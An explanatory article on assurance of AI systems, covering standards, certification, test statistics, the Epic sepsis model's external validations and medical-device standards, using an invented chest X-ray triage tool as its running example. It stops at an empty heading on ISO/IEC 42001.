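# Assurance of AI systems: standards, certification, regulation and liability, with clinical models as the main case

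## What assurance means and who provides it

Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, backed by evidence that others can examine. The word came from accountancy, and according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) it now also covers areas such as cyber security and quality management. For AI systems, it means giving people who did not build a system good reason to rely on it. Tests and inspections of the system contribute to this, as do measurement, technical standards, certification, safety regulation and legal liability.

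One invented example is software that flags collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays. In this condition, air collects between the lung and the chest wall and the lung caves in, which can kill quickly in severe cases. The software checks every adult chest X-ray from the emergency department and moves those with a likely collapse to the top of the radiologist's list. A radiologist still reads every X-ray. The maker trained the model on old X-rays from a handful of hospitals and states in its brochure that the software flags at least 90% of collapsed lungs.

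A hospital in another region is considering buying the software. To judge the figure in the brochure, it needs to know whose X-rays the maker tested on, who decided which of those patients had a collapsed lung, and whether the figure holds for the portable machines used for patients too ill to stand. It also needs to know how many false alarms its radiologists will tolerate before they stop looking at the flags, whether the version on sale is the one the maker tested, and who will tell the hospital when the software changes. It must also find out whether the maker would be liable if a patient died of a collapse that the software missed. The hospital can answer few of these questions itself, so it needs other people's answers and some reason to believe them.

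### The vocabulary, on one example

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. If the specification requires the X-ray software to return a result within a minute and to reject a picture of a knee, a tester can verify both by trying them. *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US rules on radiological devices, similarly defines verification as confirming that the builders built the system correctly. Validation means checking that the system does what its users need in the setting where they use it. The software could meet every line of its specification and still fail validation because the specification left out portable X-ray machines.

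"Validation" and "verification" also have other uses, which causes confusion. Machine-learning researchers often use "validation" for the stage of development when they tune a model and choose between candidate versions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, wants makers to avoid that usage in their applications. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), defines validation as confirming with objective evidence that a device can consistently meet the requirements of a specific intended use. The intended use is the maker's statement of what the device is for, who should use it and on whom. (The regulation behind that definition changed in February 2026, when an international quality standard replaced most of its text, but the FDA regards the requirements as substantially similar.) *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage,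 Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" more broadly, to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used in training. An outsider who checks the brochure's figure of 90 in 100 is verifying in this wider sense.

The two main international standards bodies draw the line between verification and validation in yet another place. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines verification as "confirmation of truthfulness", which can apply to results already obtained, and validation as "confirmation of plausibility" for a specific intended use. If the software is reported to have flagged 460 of 500 collapsed lungs in the maker's own test, an outsider with the records can find out whether that is true. A claim that the software will do as well next winter in a different hospital is a forecast. Checking can make it more or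 less plausible, but a careful checker should not claim to have confirmed that it is true.

Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. It includes testing, inspection, audit and certification. Certification, which is what most buyers have in mind, is a written statement by an independent body that the product, process or organisation meets the requirements.

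The buyer has to check what a certificate covers. A product certificate applies to the X-ray software itself, while a management-system certificate applies to how the maker runs its business. A firm with excellent procedures for handling complaints can still sell a poor model. Even a product certificate covers only what its standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element is not enough to establish confidence in the pot's electrical safety. Similarly, a cyber-security certificate for the X-ray software does not show a hospital how well the software reads images of the lungs.

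Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier or testing laboratory is competent to perform particular tasks. A body accredited to certify X-ray machines has not shown that it can assess a neural network that interprets X-ray images. The chain of oversight largely ends with the accreditation bodies. According to Carnahan and Phelps, these bodies attest to their own compliance with the relevant standard, and in some systems staff from similar bodies assess one another.

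### Maker, buyer and third party

ISO/IEC sort checks by who performs them. The maker carries out a first-party check, either itself or through an outside consultant whose work it controls. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, here the hospital. A third party is independent of the maker and has no interest as a user. Only a third party can certify, and the maker's own statement that it meets the requirements is called a declaration. Sources differ on where regulators fit. ISO/IEC list them as an example of the second party because they represent users, whereas *Learn the Basics*, an older NIST guide, treats government as a fourth party with its own role.

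The maker of the X-ray software knows the most about it, because the maker has the X-rays used to train it, the discarded versions and the full test results. But the maker also wants to sell it. Brundage and colleagues, who write about developers of the most capable general-purpose models, add that, whatever their motives, developers have a limited ability to anticipate the risks of what they build, and close-knit teams persuade themselves to dismiss doubts.

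The hospital can test a model on its own patients and machines, which the maker lacks. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) suggests testing by the buyer when the buyer needs a factual basis for judging compliance. But a hospital can have too few cases to test a model quickly. One that sees ten collapsed lungs a month needs ten months to collect a hundred, and by then the maker may well have released a new version.

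An independent laboratory can pool films from many hospitals and has no product to sell, but it depends on the access the maker gives it. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments of frontier AI rely on public information and publicly accessible products, which rarely reveal the conditions of a developer's own tests or whether the developer withheld bad results.

Whether independent assessment is worth paying for, and how independent it should be, depends on what happens when the product falls short. Carnahan and Phelps consider a maker's declaration generally suitable when failure would do little harm, when penalties deter false declarations, or when somebody can remove bad products from the market. ANSI suggests certification by an accredited body where the risks of non-compliance are high. A missed collapse can be fatal, so by that reasoning a declaration alone would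 not be enough for the X-ray software.

### From claim to consequence

All these arrangements follow the same sequence. Someone makes a claim that a measurement could show to be false. Someone gathers evidence, a checker examines it, and other people act on the resulting decision. If the claim later proves false, whoever made it faces a consequence.

| Link | On the X-ray software | What acts on it |
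|---|---|---|
| Claim | It flags at least 90 of every 100 collapsed lungs on adult emergency films | Regulation, which ties the claim to a stated intended use |
| Measure | The share of true cases that it flags, with a rule for deciding which cases are true | Measurement, and technical standards that fix the method |
| Evidence | Results on films that played no part in training | Measurement and direct evaluation |
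| Checker | The maker's test team, the hospital, a certifier or a regulator | Accreditation, and laws on who must check |
| Decision | A certifier issues a certificate, a regulator permits sale, the hospital buys | Certification and regulation |
| Consequence | Loss of the certificate, a recall, damages to an injured patient | Regulation and liability |

An error early in the chain carries through to the later steps. To score the software, the tester needs a reference standard, which the FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* defines as the best available method for establishing the true state of what is being examined. For a collapsed lung, that might be a panel of radiologists. If the panel misses the small collapses, software that also misses them will be scored as correct, and an honest certifier will approve the result.

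Carnahan and Phelps describe a similar sequence for ordinary goods. It starts with requirements, followed by evidence, a decision, an attestation (the formal statement that the product meets the requirements) and surveillance (the repeated checks that keep the statement valid). No step imposes consequences, and ISO/IEC state that an attestation does not in itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee, so penalties have to come from elsewhere. For children's products, for example, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent testing and backs it with civil and criminal penalties, market surveillance and a recall system.

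Without some such penalty, a buyer has little reason to trust one maker's claims over another's. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) explains the result using the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". When good and bad systems are marketed in the same language, buyers cannot tell them apart and discount every claim equally, so a maker that paid for careful testing cannot earn the money back. Publishing a model's weaknesses can even hurt its maker, because competitors and plaintiffs can use them, while a rival that publishes nothing avoids that risk. The paper argues for independent certification, and its survey evidence comes from investors. Of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% thought that firms with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. This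 is limited evidence about hospitals. The argument probably applies to them too, though a certificate will separate careful makers from careless ones only if false claims are penalised.

Standards matter because they let outsiders interpret the evidence. A hospital that runs the software on its own films learns something even without a standard, but it cannot easily compare its result with anyone else's. The UK government's statement that "without standards we have advice, not assurance" therefore seems too strong.

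Direct evaluation examines the system itself. Evaluators run the software on inputs they choose, prove mathematically that it has some property, or study its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and the activity inside it as it processes a film. This can reveal facts that an audit of the maker's procedures would not, such as that the flag disappears when a film is slightly overexposed. The rest of the chain addresses whether that matters in a given emergency department and who pays if it does.

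### Why AI strains the chain

The chain developed around manufactured goods. Carnahan and Phelps use a water pipe to explain performance standards. The standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test method, but lets the manufacturer choose the material. An inspector can burst a few pipes and be fairly confident in the rest of the batch, because all the pipes are the same and will carry the same water.

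Nobody wrote down for the X-ray model what a collapsed lung looks like. Training adjusted its weights until its answers matched the labels on old films, so there is no specification against which to verify how it recognises one. Suppose that doctors had already treated most of the collapsed lungs in the training films. Those films would also show the chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, and the model could score well by finding drains. It would then miss the untreated patients, who are the ones who need it. The FDA says in its draft guidance that many models are opaque and rely on correlations that may not map onto any biologically plausible mechanism. Validation on patients therefore has to provide much of the assurance that verification provides for a pump or a pipe.

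Another difficulty is that a model or the data it receives can change after testing. The FDA glossary defines a locked model as one that gives the same output each time for the same input and does not change with use, whereas a continually learning model keeps adapting to new data. Locking the X-ray software makes it more like the pipe, but its performance can still decline even though its weights stay the same. If the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to serve an older population, the films may no longer resemble the ones in the test. The FDA calls this data drift. The broader term is distribution shift, which covers any difference between a model's test data and the data it receives in use. Large general-purpose systems change faster. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and they propose that each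 finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions fail. Findings about a locked X-ray reader should stay accurate for longer, but the same rule would suit them.

The X-ray software takes one kind of image and gives one kind of answer, so a tester can say what a representative sample would be. A foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which developers build many different products, accepts almost any question in almost any words. If the maker replaced its software with an assistant built on such a model, and staff could ask it anything about an X-ray, the tester would have no list of inputs to sample from. The maker would also inherit any flaws in a model it did not train. Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if somebody has audited the underlying model too.

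Performance also depends on the setting, not just the model's weights. If a hospital has no radiologist on duty at night, even a correct flag waits until morning. Papakonstantinou and colleagues distinguish outputs, such as test scores, from outcomes, the effects on people once a system is in use, and criticize current evaluation for focusing almost entirely on outputs. The FDA's draft guidance partly addresses this by recommending that makers describe the intended users, the environment and how the output fits into clinical work, but these descriptions don't measure what happens in practice.

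### Why medicine is the main case

Regulators have been checking AI products in medicine for longer than in any other field, and someone is answerable for each stage of the process. Manufacturers must state an intended use. Reviewers examine the evidence before sale, and in the United States the review route depends on the device's risk and novelty. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, and injured patients can sue. General-purpose models have had no system this complete. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) found no US federal law or regulation that applied to systems such as large language models. It also describes firms that do not know which of the many frameworks and standards to follow or whom to hire to check them.

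Medicine is also an easy case in one respect. Whether a lung has collapsed, for example, is a yes-or-no question that a CT scan can usually settle. Much of what people ask of a general-purpose model has no such answer. Even within medicine, the FDA expects products that use generative AI to bring "new regulatory complexities".

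## What test results on patients can and cannot show

The maker of the X-ray software claims that it flags at least 90% of collapsed lungs. To get a figure like that, testers collect films, establish which patients had a collapsed lung, run the software on every film and count how many of the collapsed lungs it flagged. Their choices at each step can change the result a lot.

### How testers score a model

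Suppose the testers pick 500 chest X-rays showing large, obvious lung collapses and 500 of healthy young adults. The software will probably do very well, because the set leaves out small collapses and patients whose lungs look abnormal for other reasons. A fairer test would use every chest X-ray taken of adults in the emergency department over several months.

The testers then use the reference standard to divide the patients into ill and healthy. They calculate the software's sensitivity, which is the share of ill patients it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged. The figure in the brochure is a sensitivity, which means little on its own because software that flagged every film would score 100%.

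Most models produce a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which the model flags the patient. A lower threshold catches more collapses but raises more false alarms. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model scores 1, and Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, liken 0.5 to a coin flip. News stories often report an AUROC of 0.63 as "right 63% of the time", which is a different quantity. A hospital has to run the model at one threshold, so it also needs to know the sensitivity and the share of correct flags at that threshold.

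A model is well calibrated if the risks it gives match how often patients actually have the condition. For example, about 20 in 100 of the patients given a 20% risk should have it. A model can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Halving every score from a well-calibrated model would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order, but every stated risk would be half what it should be.

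An overall figure can also hide poor results in one group of patients. If the software catches 95% of collapses on fixed machines but 45% on portable ones, and one collapse in ten is imaged on a portable machine, its overall sensitivity is still 90%. Testers therefore report results separately by factors such as machine, age and sex.

In a retrospective test, the cheapest kind, the testers run the software on stored films. Stored records can make the results misleading because they may include information entered hours after the model would have had to give its answer. An external test uses patients from hospitals that contributed nothing to the model's development. In a prospective test, the team fixes the software version and the scoring rules, then follows new patients as they arrive. The team sometimes hides the software's flags from doctors so that the flags cannot affect care. A test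 that is both external and prospective comes closest to the buyer's situation.

### How many of the flags are right

Suppose the software has a true sensitivity of 90% and a true specificity of 95%, and reads films from 10,000 patients. The share of its flags that are correct, called the positive predictive value, depends heavily on how common the condition is.

| Among 10,000 patients | If 2% have a collapsed lung | If 10% do |
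|---|---|---|
| Patients with a collapsed lung | 200 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags (90% of them) | 180 | 900 |
| False alarms (5% of the others) | 490 | 450 |
| Share of flags that are right | 180 of 670, about 27% | 900 of 1,350, about 67% |

The software is equally accurate in both columns. If the maker had tested it on a set in which half the patients were ill, about 95% of the flags would have been right. A hospital that expected the same would get a lower percentage.

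Whether 27% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. Here a flag moves a film up the list, and a radiologist reads every film anyway, so a false alarm makes another patient's film wait a few minutes longer. If each flag called a surgeon urgently to the bedside, staff would soon lose patience.

### How many patients a test needs

A model can score well by luck when it is tested on only a few patients. If its true sensitivity is *p* and the test includes *n* patients with the condition, the measured sensitivity will fall within about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of the truth in 95% of such tests. For a model that detects collapsed lungs, setting *p* at 0.9 and the margin at 0.05 gives *n* = 139 patients with a collapsed lung. At 2% prevalence, testers would need about 6,950 unselected films to find that many, and a hospital that sees ten cases a month would need 14 months.

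Even then, a measured 90% would mean that the true rate is probably between 85% and 95%, which does not establish "at least 90%". A result of 460 flagged out of 500 comes closer, but the range still runs from just under 90% to about 94%. Subgroups have wider margins. If 14 of the 139 collapses appear on portable films, the margin for that group is about 16 points either way.

Rare failures need a different calculation, because a test may well produce none. Suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of cases and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

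(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication, and said it was valid for more than 30 patients. A surgeon with 60 operations and no complications can rule out only complication rates above 5%.

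By the same rule, 300 cases without a failure support a failure rate below 1%, and about 30,000 support one below 1 in 10,000. With one failure, the bound rises to roughly 4.7/*n*, so the 1% claim needs about 470 cases. The cases also have to be independent, so ten films of one patient don't count as ten cases, and they have to be of the kind the claim covers. To show that the software misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 collapses, testers would need 30,000 collapsed lungs without a miss, which means 1.5 million unselected films at 2% prevalence. The hospital with ten collapses a month would take 250 years to see that many collapses.

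### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for the most critical systems in airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

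In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test such software. For a system to have only a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure must be about 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

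Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the failures of one experimental program and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Running several separately written programs and taking a vote on their outputs helps less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini explain that different programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

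Littlewood and Strigini also examined how much confidence a period without failures justifies. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the system will run another *t* hours without one is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of another thousand is therefore one half. Concluding more than that requires a strong prior belief that the system is reliable, and the usual grounds for such beliefs are weak. For example, if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the same style of reasoning gives it a probability of 11/12 of succeeding the next time, which is far below the confidence an airliner needs.

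When Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they argued that the limit on what anyone can show depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing someone will pay for. They rejected some readers' view that these papers had set a fixed limit. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that testers can speed up. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to about 16 months.

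The X-ray software is much closer to that exception than to a flight computer. It can process 30,000 stored films in about a day. But someone has to decide whether each answer was right, as Butler and Finelli noted, and Littlewood and Strigini found in 2011 that cheap computing had shifted the doubt to this step. For a collapsed lung, checking each film takes a CT scan or a panel of radiologists.

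Makers of most clinical models also claim far less reliability than is claimed for a flight computer. A claimed sensitivity of 90% can be tested on a few hundred patients with the condition. Littlewood and Strigini gave robotic surgery as an example where modest reliability may be enough, since human surgeons fail fairly often and a moderately dependable robot could still lower the risk. The aviation argument would apply if a maker proposed to remove the radiologist and claimed that the software would almost never miss a fatal collapsed lung.

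### When a good score misleads

These calculations assume that the test patients resemble future patients and that the reference standard is right. If either assumption is false, more data will narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

Distribution shift violates the first assumption, and its causes can be mundane. *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, from the Pew Charitable Trusts, describes an algorithm that searched health records for lung cancer patients with certain tumour mutations. It worked well in Washington state but much less well in Kentucky, where the records used different terms for types of cancer.

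When a condition is rare, small errors in the reference standard can greatly distort measured sensitivity. Suppose 10,000 patients are tested, of whom 200 have a collapsed lung. If the panel wrongly labels 1% of the other 9,800 as having one, it adds 98 false cases. Software that makes no mistakes would correctly leave those 98 unflagged, but its measured sensitivity would be 200 out of 298, or 67%. Errors that the software and the panel share inflate measured sensitivity.

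Test data can also leak into training. If a patient had five chest X-rays and the developers put three in the training set and two in the test set, the model may do well on the test by recognising the patient's ribs or pacemaker. Developers can prevent this by keeping all of a patient's X-rays in the same set, and testing at a different hospital also makes overlap less likely. Leakage is harder to prevent with a general-purpose model trained on text from the public web, because that text may include the test questions and answers.

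Developers can fit a model to a test without training on it. Suppose they build 20 versions, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, and score all of them on the same 139 collapses. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best will score around 94% or 95% by luck. Publishing only that score overstates the model's sensitivity, even if the result for every film is reported truthfully. Developers can avoid this by setting aside a separate group of patients and using it for a single test of the version they choose.

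Finally, a test of the software alone leaves out the people who use it. Radiologists who come to rely on the flags may read unflagged films less carefully and miss a collapse they would otherwise have caught. They may also tire of false alarms and ignore the flags, in which case the software's sensitivity does not help patients.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Several of these problems appeared together in a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals were using. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic health records, sells the model, which uses each patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic developed the first version on data from three health-care organisations and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

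In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model, using 38,455 stays at their own hospital from 2018 and 2019. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis. The researchers excluded scores that came too late to be useful, and found an AUROC of 0.63. The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8. At that threshold the model raised an alert in 18% of stays and missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct. An early warning should most help patients whom doctors have not treated in time. The model flagged 183 such patients, or 7% of all 2,552 patients with sepsis. MedCity News (2021) mistakenly reported this as 7% of the patients whose sepsis clinicians had missed, a smaller group.

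Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the reference standard. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted on it, for example by ordering antibiotics, so its model in effect predicted when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Singh attributed the difference to definitions and did not accuse Epic of a faulty analysis.

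According to Pew, Epic objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had overlooked two earlier studies. The calibration objection has some merit for the alert figures, which depend on the threshold. It has less merit for the AUROC, which depends on how the model ranks patients, because only refitting the model could have changed that ranking, not rescaling the scores or moving the threshold.

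Michigan's result was not unusual. Patel and colleagues pooled three external studies of the model's first version and got an AUROC of 0.65. One of those studies covered nine hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, below Epic's range at every hospital. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients who had cancer or several illnesses at once, as the University of Michigan reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

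Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at timing in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, a later study of 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital. They scored the same model three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Patients with sepsis flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
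| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that clinicians suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Kamran and colleagues call the cause label leakage. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture or antibiotics, the order enters the record, and the model's score can reflect what the doctor already thinks. In the last row, 5% of flags were right when 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis, so a flag gave the doctor almost no information. Using only the early part of a stay also leaves the model with less data, which may explain part of the drop.

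The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. It attributes this as much to workload and alert fatigue as to the model.

Epic released a second version in 2022, and it is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own records. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. It still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, so most of the weakness that Kamran and colleagues had found was gone. After accounting for sepsis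 rates, the researchers found no age, sex, racial or ethnic group for which the model performed markedly better or worse.

False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC, 0.92, and 20% of its flagged patients had sepsis. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUROC, 0.85, but 26% of its flagged patients had sepsis, because the condition was more than three times as common there. The score needed to reach 60% sensitivity was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or raise many more false alarms than it expected. These percentages count whole visits. If each prediction is counted separately, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within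 12 hours.

The study has gaps that make the model look better than it is. Following Epic's advice, it left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The study's definition of sepsis also required a culture and antibiotics, so it missed patients whose sepsis nobody treated. And because the alerts were live, they may have prompted some of the orders that counted as evidence of sepsis. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring. They did not set out to measure whether fewer patients died. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

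The first version spread without FDA authorisation. Pew says it "did not have to undergo" FDA review before use and that no formal system monitored its performance across hospitals. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA has since authorised a competing sepsis tool from Prenosis, and on 30 April 2026 the FDA cleared another from Bayesian Health. The announcement in Health IT Outcomes calls Bayesian Health's product the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to gain clearance, which implies that Epic's had not been cleared by then.

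Some papers do not clearly separate FDA-cleared devices from models the FDA did not review. For example, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) cites the cases missed by the Epic model in a passage on the risks of FDA-cleared devices, without mentioning that the model was not FDA-cleared. Hospitals adopted the Epic model without FDA review, so its figures are not evidence against the FDA's review of other devices.

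## Technical standards for AI and medical software

Epic and the Michigan researchers reached different figures for the same sepsis model largely because they defined sepsis differently. A technical standard can settle such choices in advance. It is a document that records how people with an interest in a subject have agreed to do something, such as test a product or run a factory. Faveri and colleagues point to a collection of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. But the standards that makers of clinical software mostly follow would not have settled the argument over sepsis, because they govern how the maker works and do not specify how accurate the model must be.

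### How committees write a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private bodies whose members are national standards organisations. Experts from the member countries draft a text in committee, the members comment and vote on it, and the committee works through the objections. Both organisations aim for consensus, which in ISO's usage means that no important interest keeps opposing the text on a substantial point, although a few members can still vote no.

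CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts, work in much the same way, except that the European Commission can request a standard to support a law. The Commission described the steps in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A committee writes the draft, with Commission officials attending as non-voting observers. Anyone may comment during a public enquiry. Once the standards bodies have finished the text, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

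### How a standard gains legal force

Standards are voluntary by default, but a regulator can make one mandatory by referring to it in a binding rule. In February 2026, the FDA replaced most of its own quality rules for devices with the international standard ISO 13485, and US device makers must now meet the standard's 2016 edition by law.

FDA recognition of a standard has a weaker effect. The agency keeps a list of standards it accepts, and a manufacturer that declares conformity with one can usually submit less evidence on the points that standard covers. A manufacturer may also ignore the list and supply its own evidence.

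In the EU, a harmonised standard takes legal effect once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. Products that follow it then have a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that they meet the matching legal requirements. Under the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, the presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, so the Commission overstated its scope when it told the Ombudsman that manufacturers relying on such standards are "automatically deemed compliant" with the legislation. Use of a harmonised standard is generally voluntary, according to *AI standardisation* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, but a firm that doesn't use one has to demonstrate compliance without the presumption.

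Contracts can also make a standard binding. The hospital buying the X-ray software could require in the purchase contract that the software conform to a named standard. It would then have a claim against the maker if the software did not conform, even if no law mentioned the standard.

### Standards for products and for organisations

ISO 15197 is a performance standard for the glucose meters that people with diabetes use at home. At least 95% of a meter's readings must fall within 15 mg/dL of the laboratory value when the true level is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15% of it at higher levels. A laboratory can test whether a meter passes even if it has never seen that meter before.

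A process standard governs how an organisation works, so an auditor checks compliance mainly by reading records and interviewing staff. The three central standards for medical software are ISO 13485 on quality management, ISO 14971 on risk management and IEC 62304 on the software life cycle. All three are process standards, and none sets a minimum sensitivity for any product.

ISO 13485 covers the procedures and records a device maker uses to control its work. The X-ray company would have to write down what the software must do, review the design at planned stages, verify and validate it, and investigate complaints. If it bought labelled films from a contractor, it would have to set requirements for the labels and check what arrived. Its validation plan must include acceptance criteria and, where appropriate, a reason for the sample size. The company chooses most of those criteria itself,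 within any legal limits.

### One risk entry for the X-ray software

ISO 14971 gives manufacturers a method for finding and reducing the ways a medical device could cause harm. It defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the manufacturer has taken precautions. The standard sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk, so the manufacturer decides in advance which risks it will accept.

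Suppose again that 2% of 10,000 emergency patients have a collapsed lung and that the software flags 90% of them. The maker's risk file might include the following entry, in which the death rates and the limit are invented.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A wrong result: the software does not flag a collapsed lung |
| Hazardous situation | The patient waits behind flagged patients, and staff take the missing flag as reassurance |
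| Harm and severity | Death from late treatment, the highest grade on the maker's scale |
| Probability before precautions | 20 missed patients, of whom 1 in 20 dies of the delay: 1 death per 10,000 patients |
| The maker's limit | 1 death per 100,000 patients |
| Precaution | A cap on waiting time, after which any unread film moves to the top of the list |
| Residual risk | 1 in 200 of the missed patients dies of the delay: 1 death per 100,000 patients |

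ISO 14971 ranks precautions by preference. The maker should first try to remove the risk through design, perhaps by training the model on more films from portable machines. Protective measures such as the waiting-time cap come next, followed by warnings and user training. The maker must then confirm that the precaution works and look for new risks it creates. The waiting-time cap, for example, could move a film up the list ahead of one showing a real collapse. If the residual risk were still over the limit and no further precaution were practicable, the maker could weigh it against the medical benefit. The maker should later update the risk estimates using reports from hospitals that use the software.

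The entry is accurate only if the 90% sensitivity figure is correct. If the true sensitivity at a hospital is 60%, the software misses 80 patients, and the residual risk is four times the maker's limit while the file still lists it as acceptable. The proportion of missed patients who die is even harder to estimate, and a maker may have little evidence beyond published cases and the opinion of a few doctors. ISO 14971 permits expert judgement of this kind. An auditor would check that the maker had estimated the probability and recorded its grounds, and could question a figure that looked careless, but would not normally run the software on films.

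### Software and its versions

IEC 62304 covers building and maintaining medical software. The maker first assigns the software to a safety class according to the worst injury it could contribute to, after allowing for safeguards outside the software. Class A has the fewest requirements, and class C, for software that could contribute to death or serious injury, has the most. The maker of the X-ray software might argue for a lower class because a radiologist reads every film, but a patient could still die from waiting longer for that reading. The maker must also plan the development, test the software against written requirements, track every fault and control versions. With good version control, the maker can tell the hospital whether the software on sale is the version it tested, which was one of the hospital's original questions.

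When the committee wrote the standard, engineers had no agreed way to estimate how often software would fail, so a maker has to assume that a failure will happen and judge the risk by its consequences. This is consistent with the aviation researchers' doubts about testing for very rare failures. The approach suits ordinary bugs, such as a crash on an unusual file, better than a missed collapse, where the code may run exactly as its programmers intended and the model may still give the wrong answer. The first edition dates from 2006 and its amendment from 2015, before most AI products reached hospitals, and work on a second edition followed. In 2023, American and British standards bodies published guidance on machine learning to supplement ISO 14971, which highlights problems such as biased data and changes in performance over time.

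### ISO/IEC 42001

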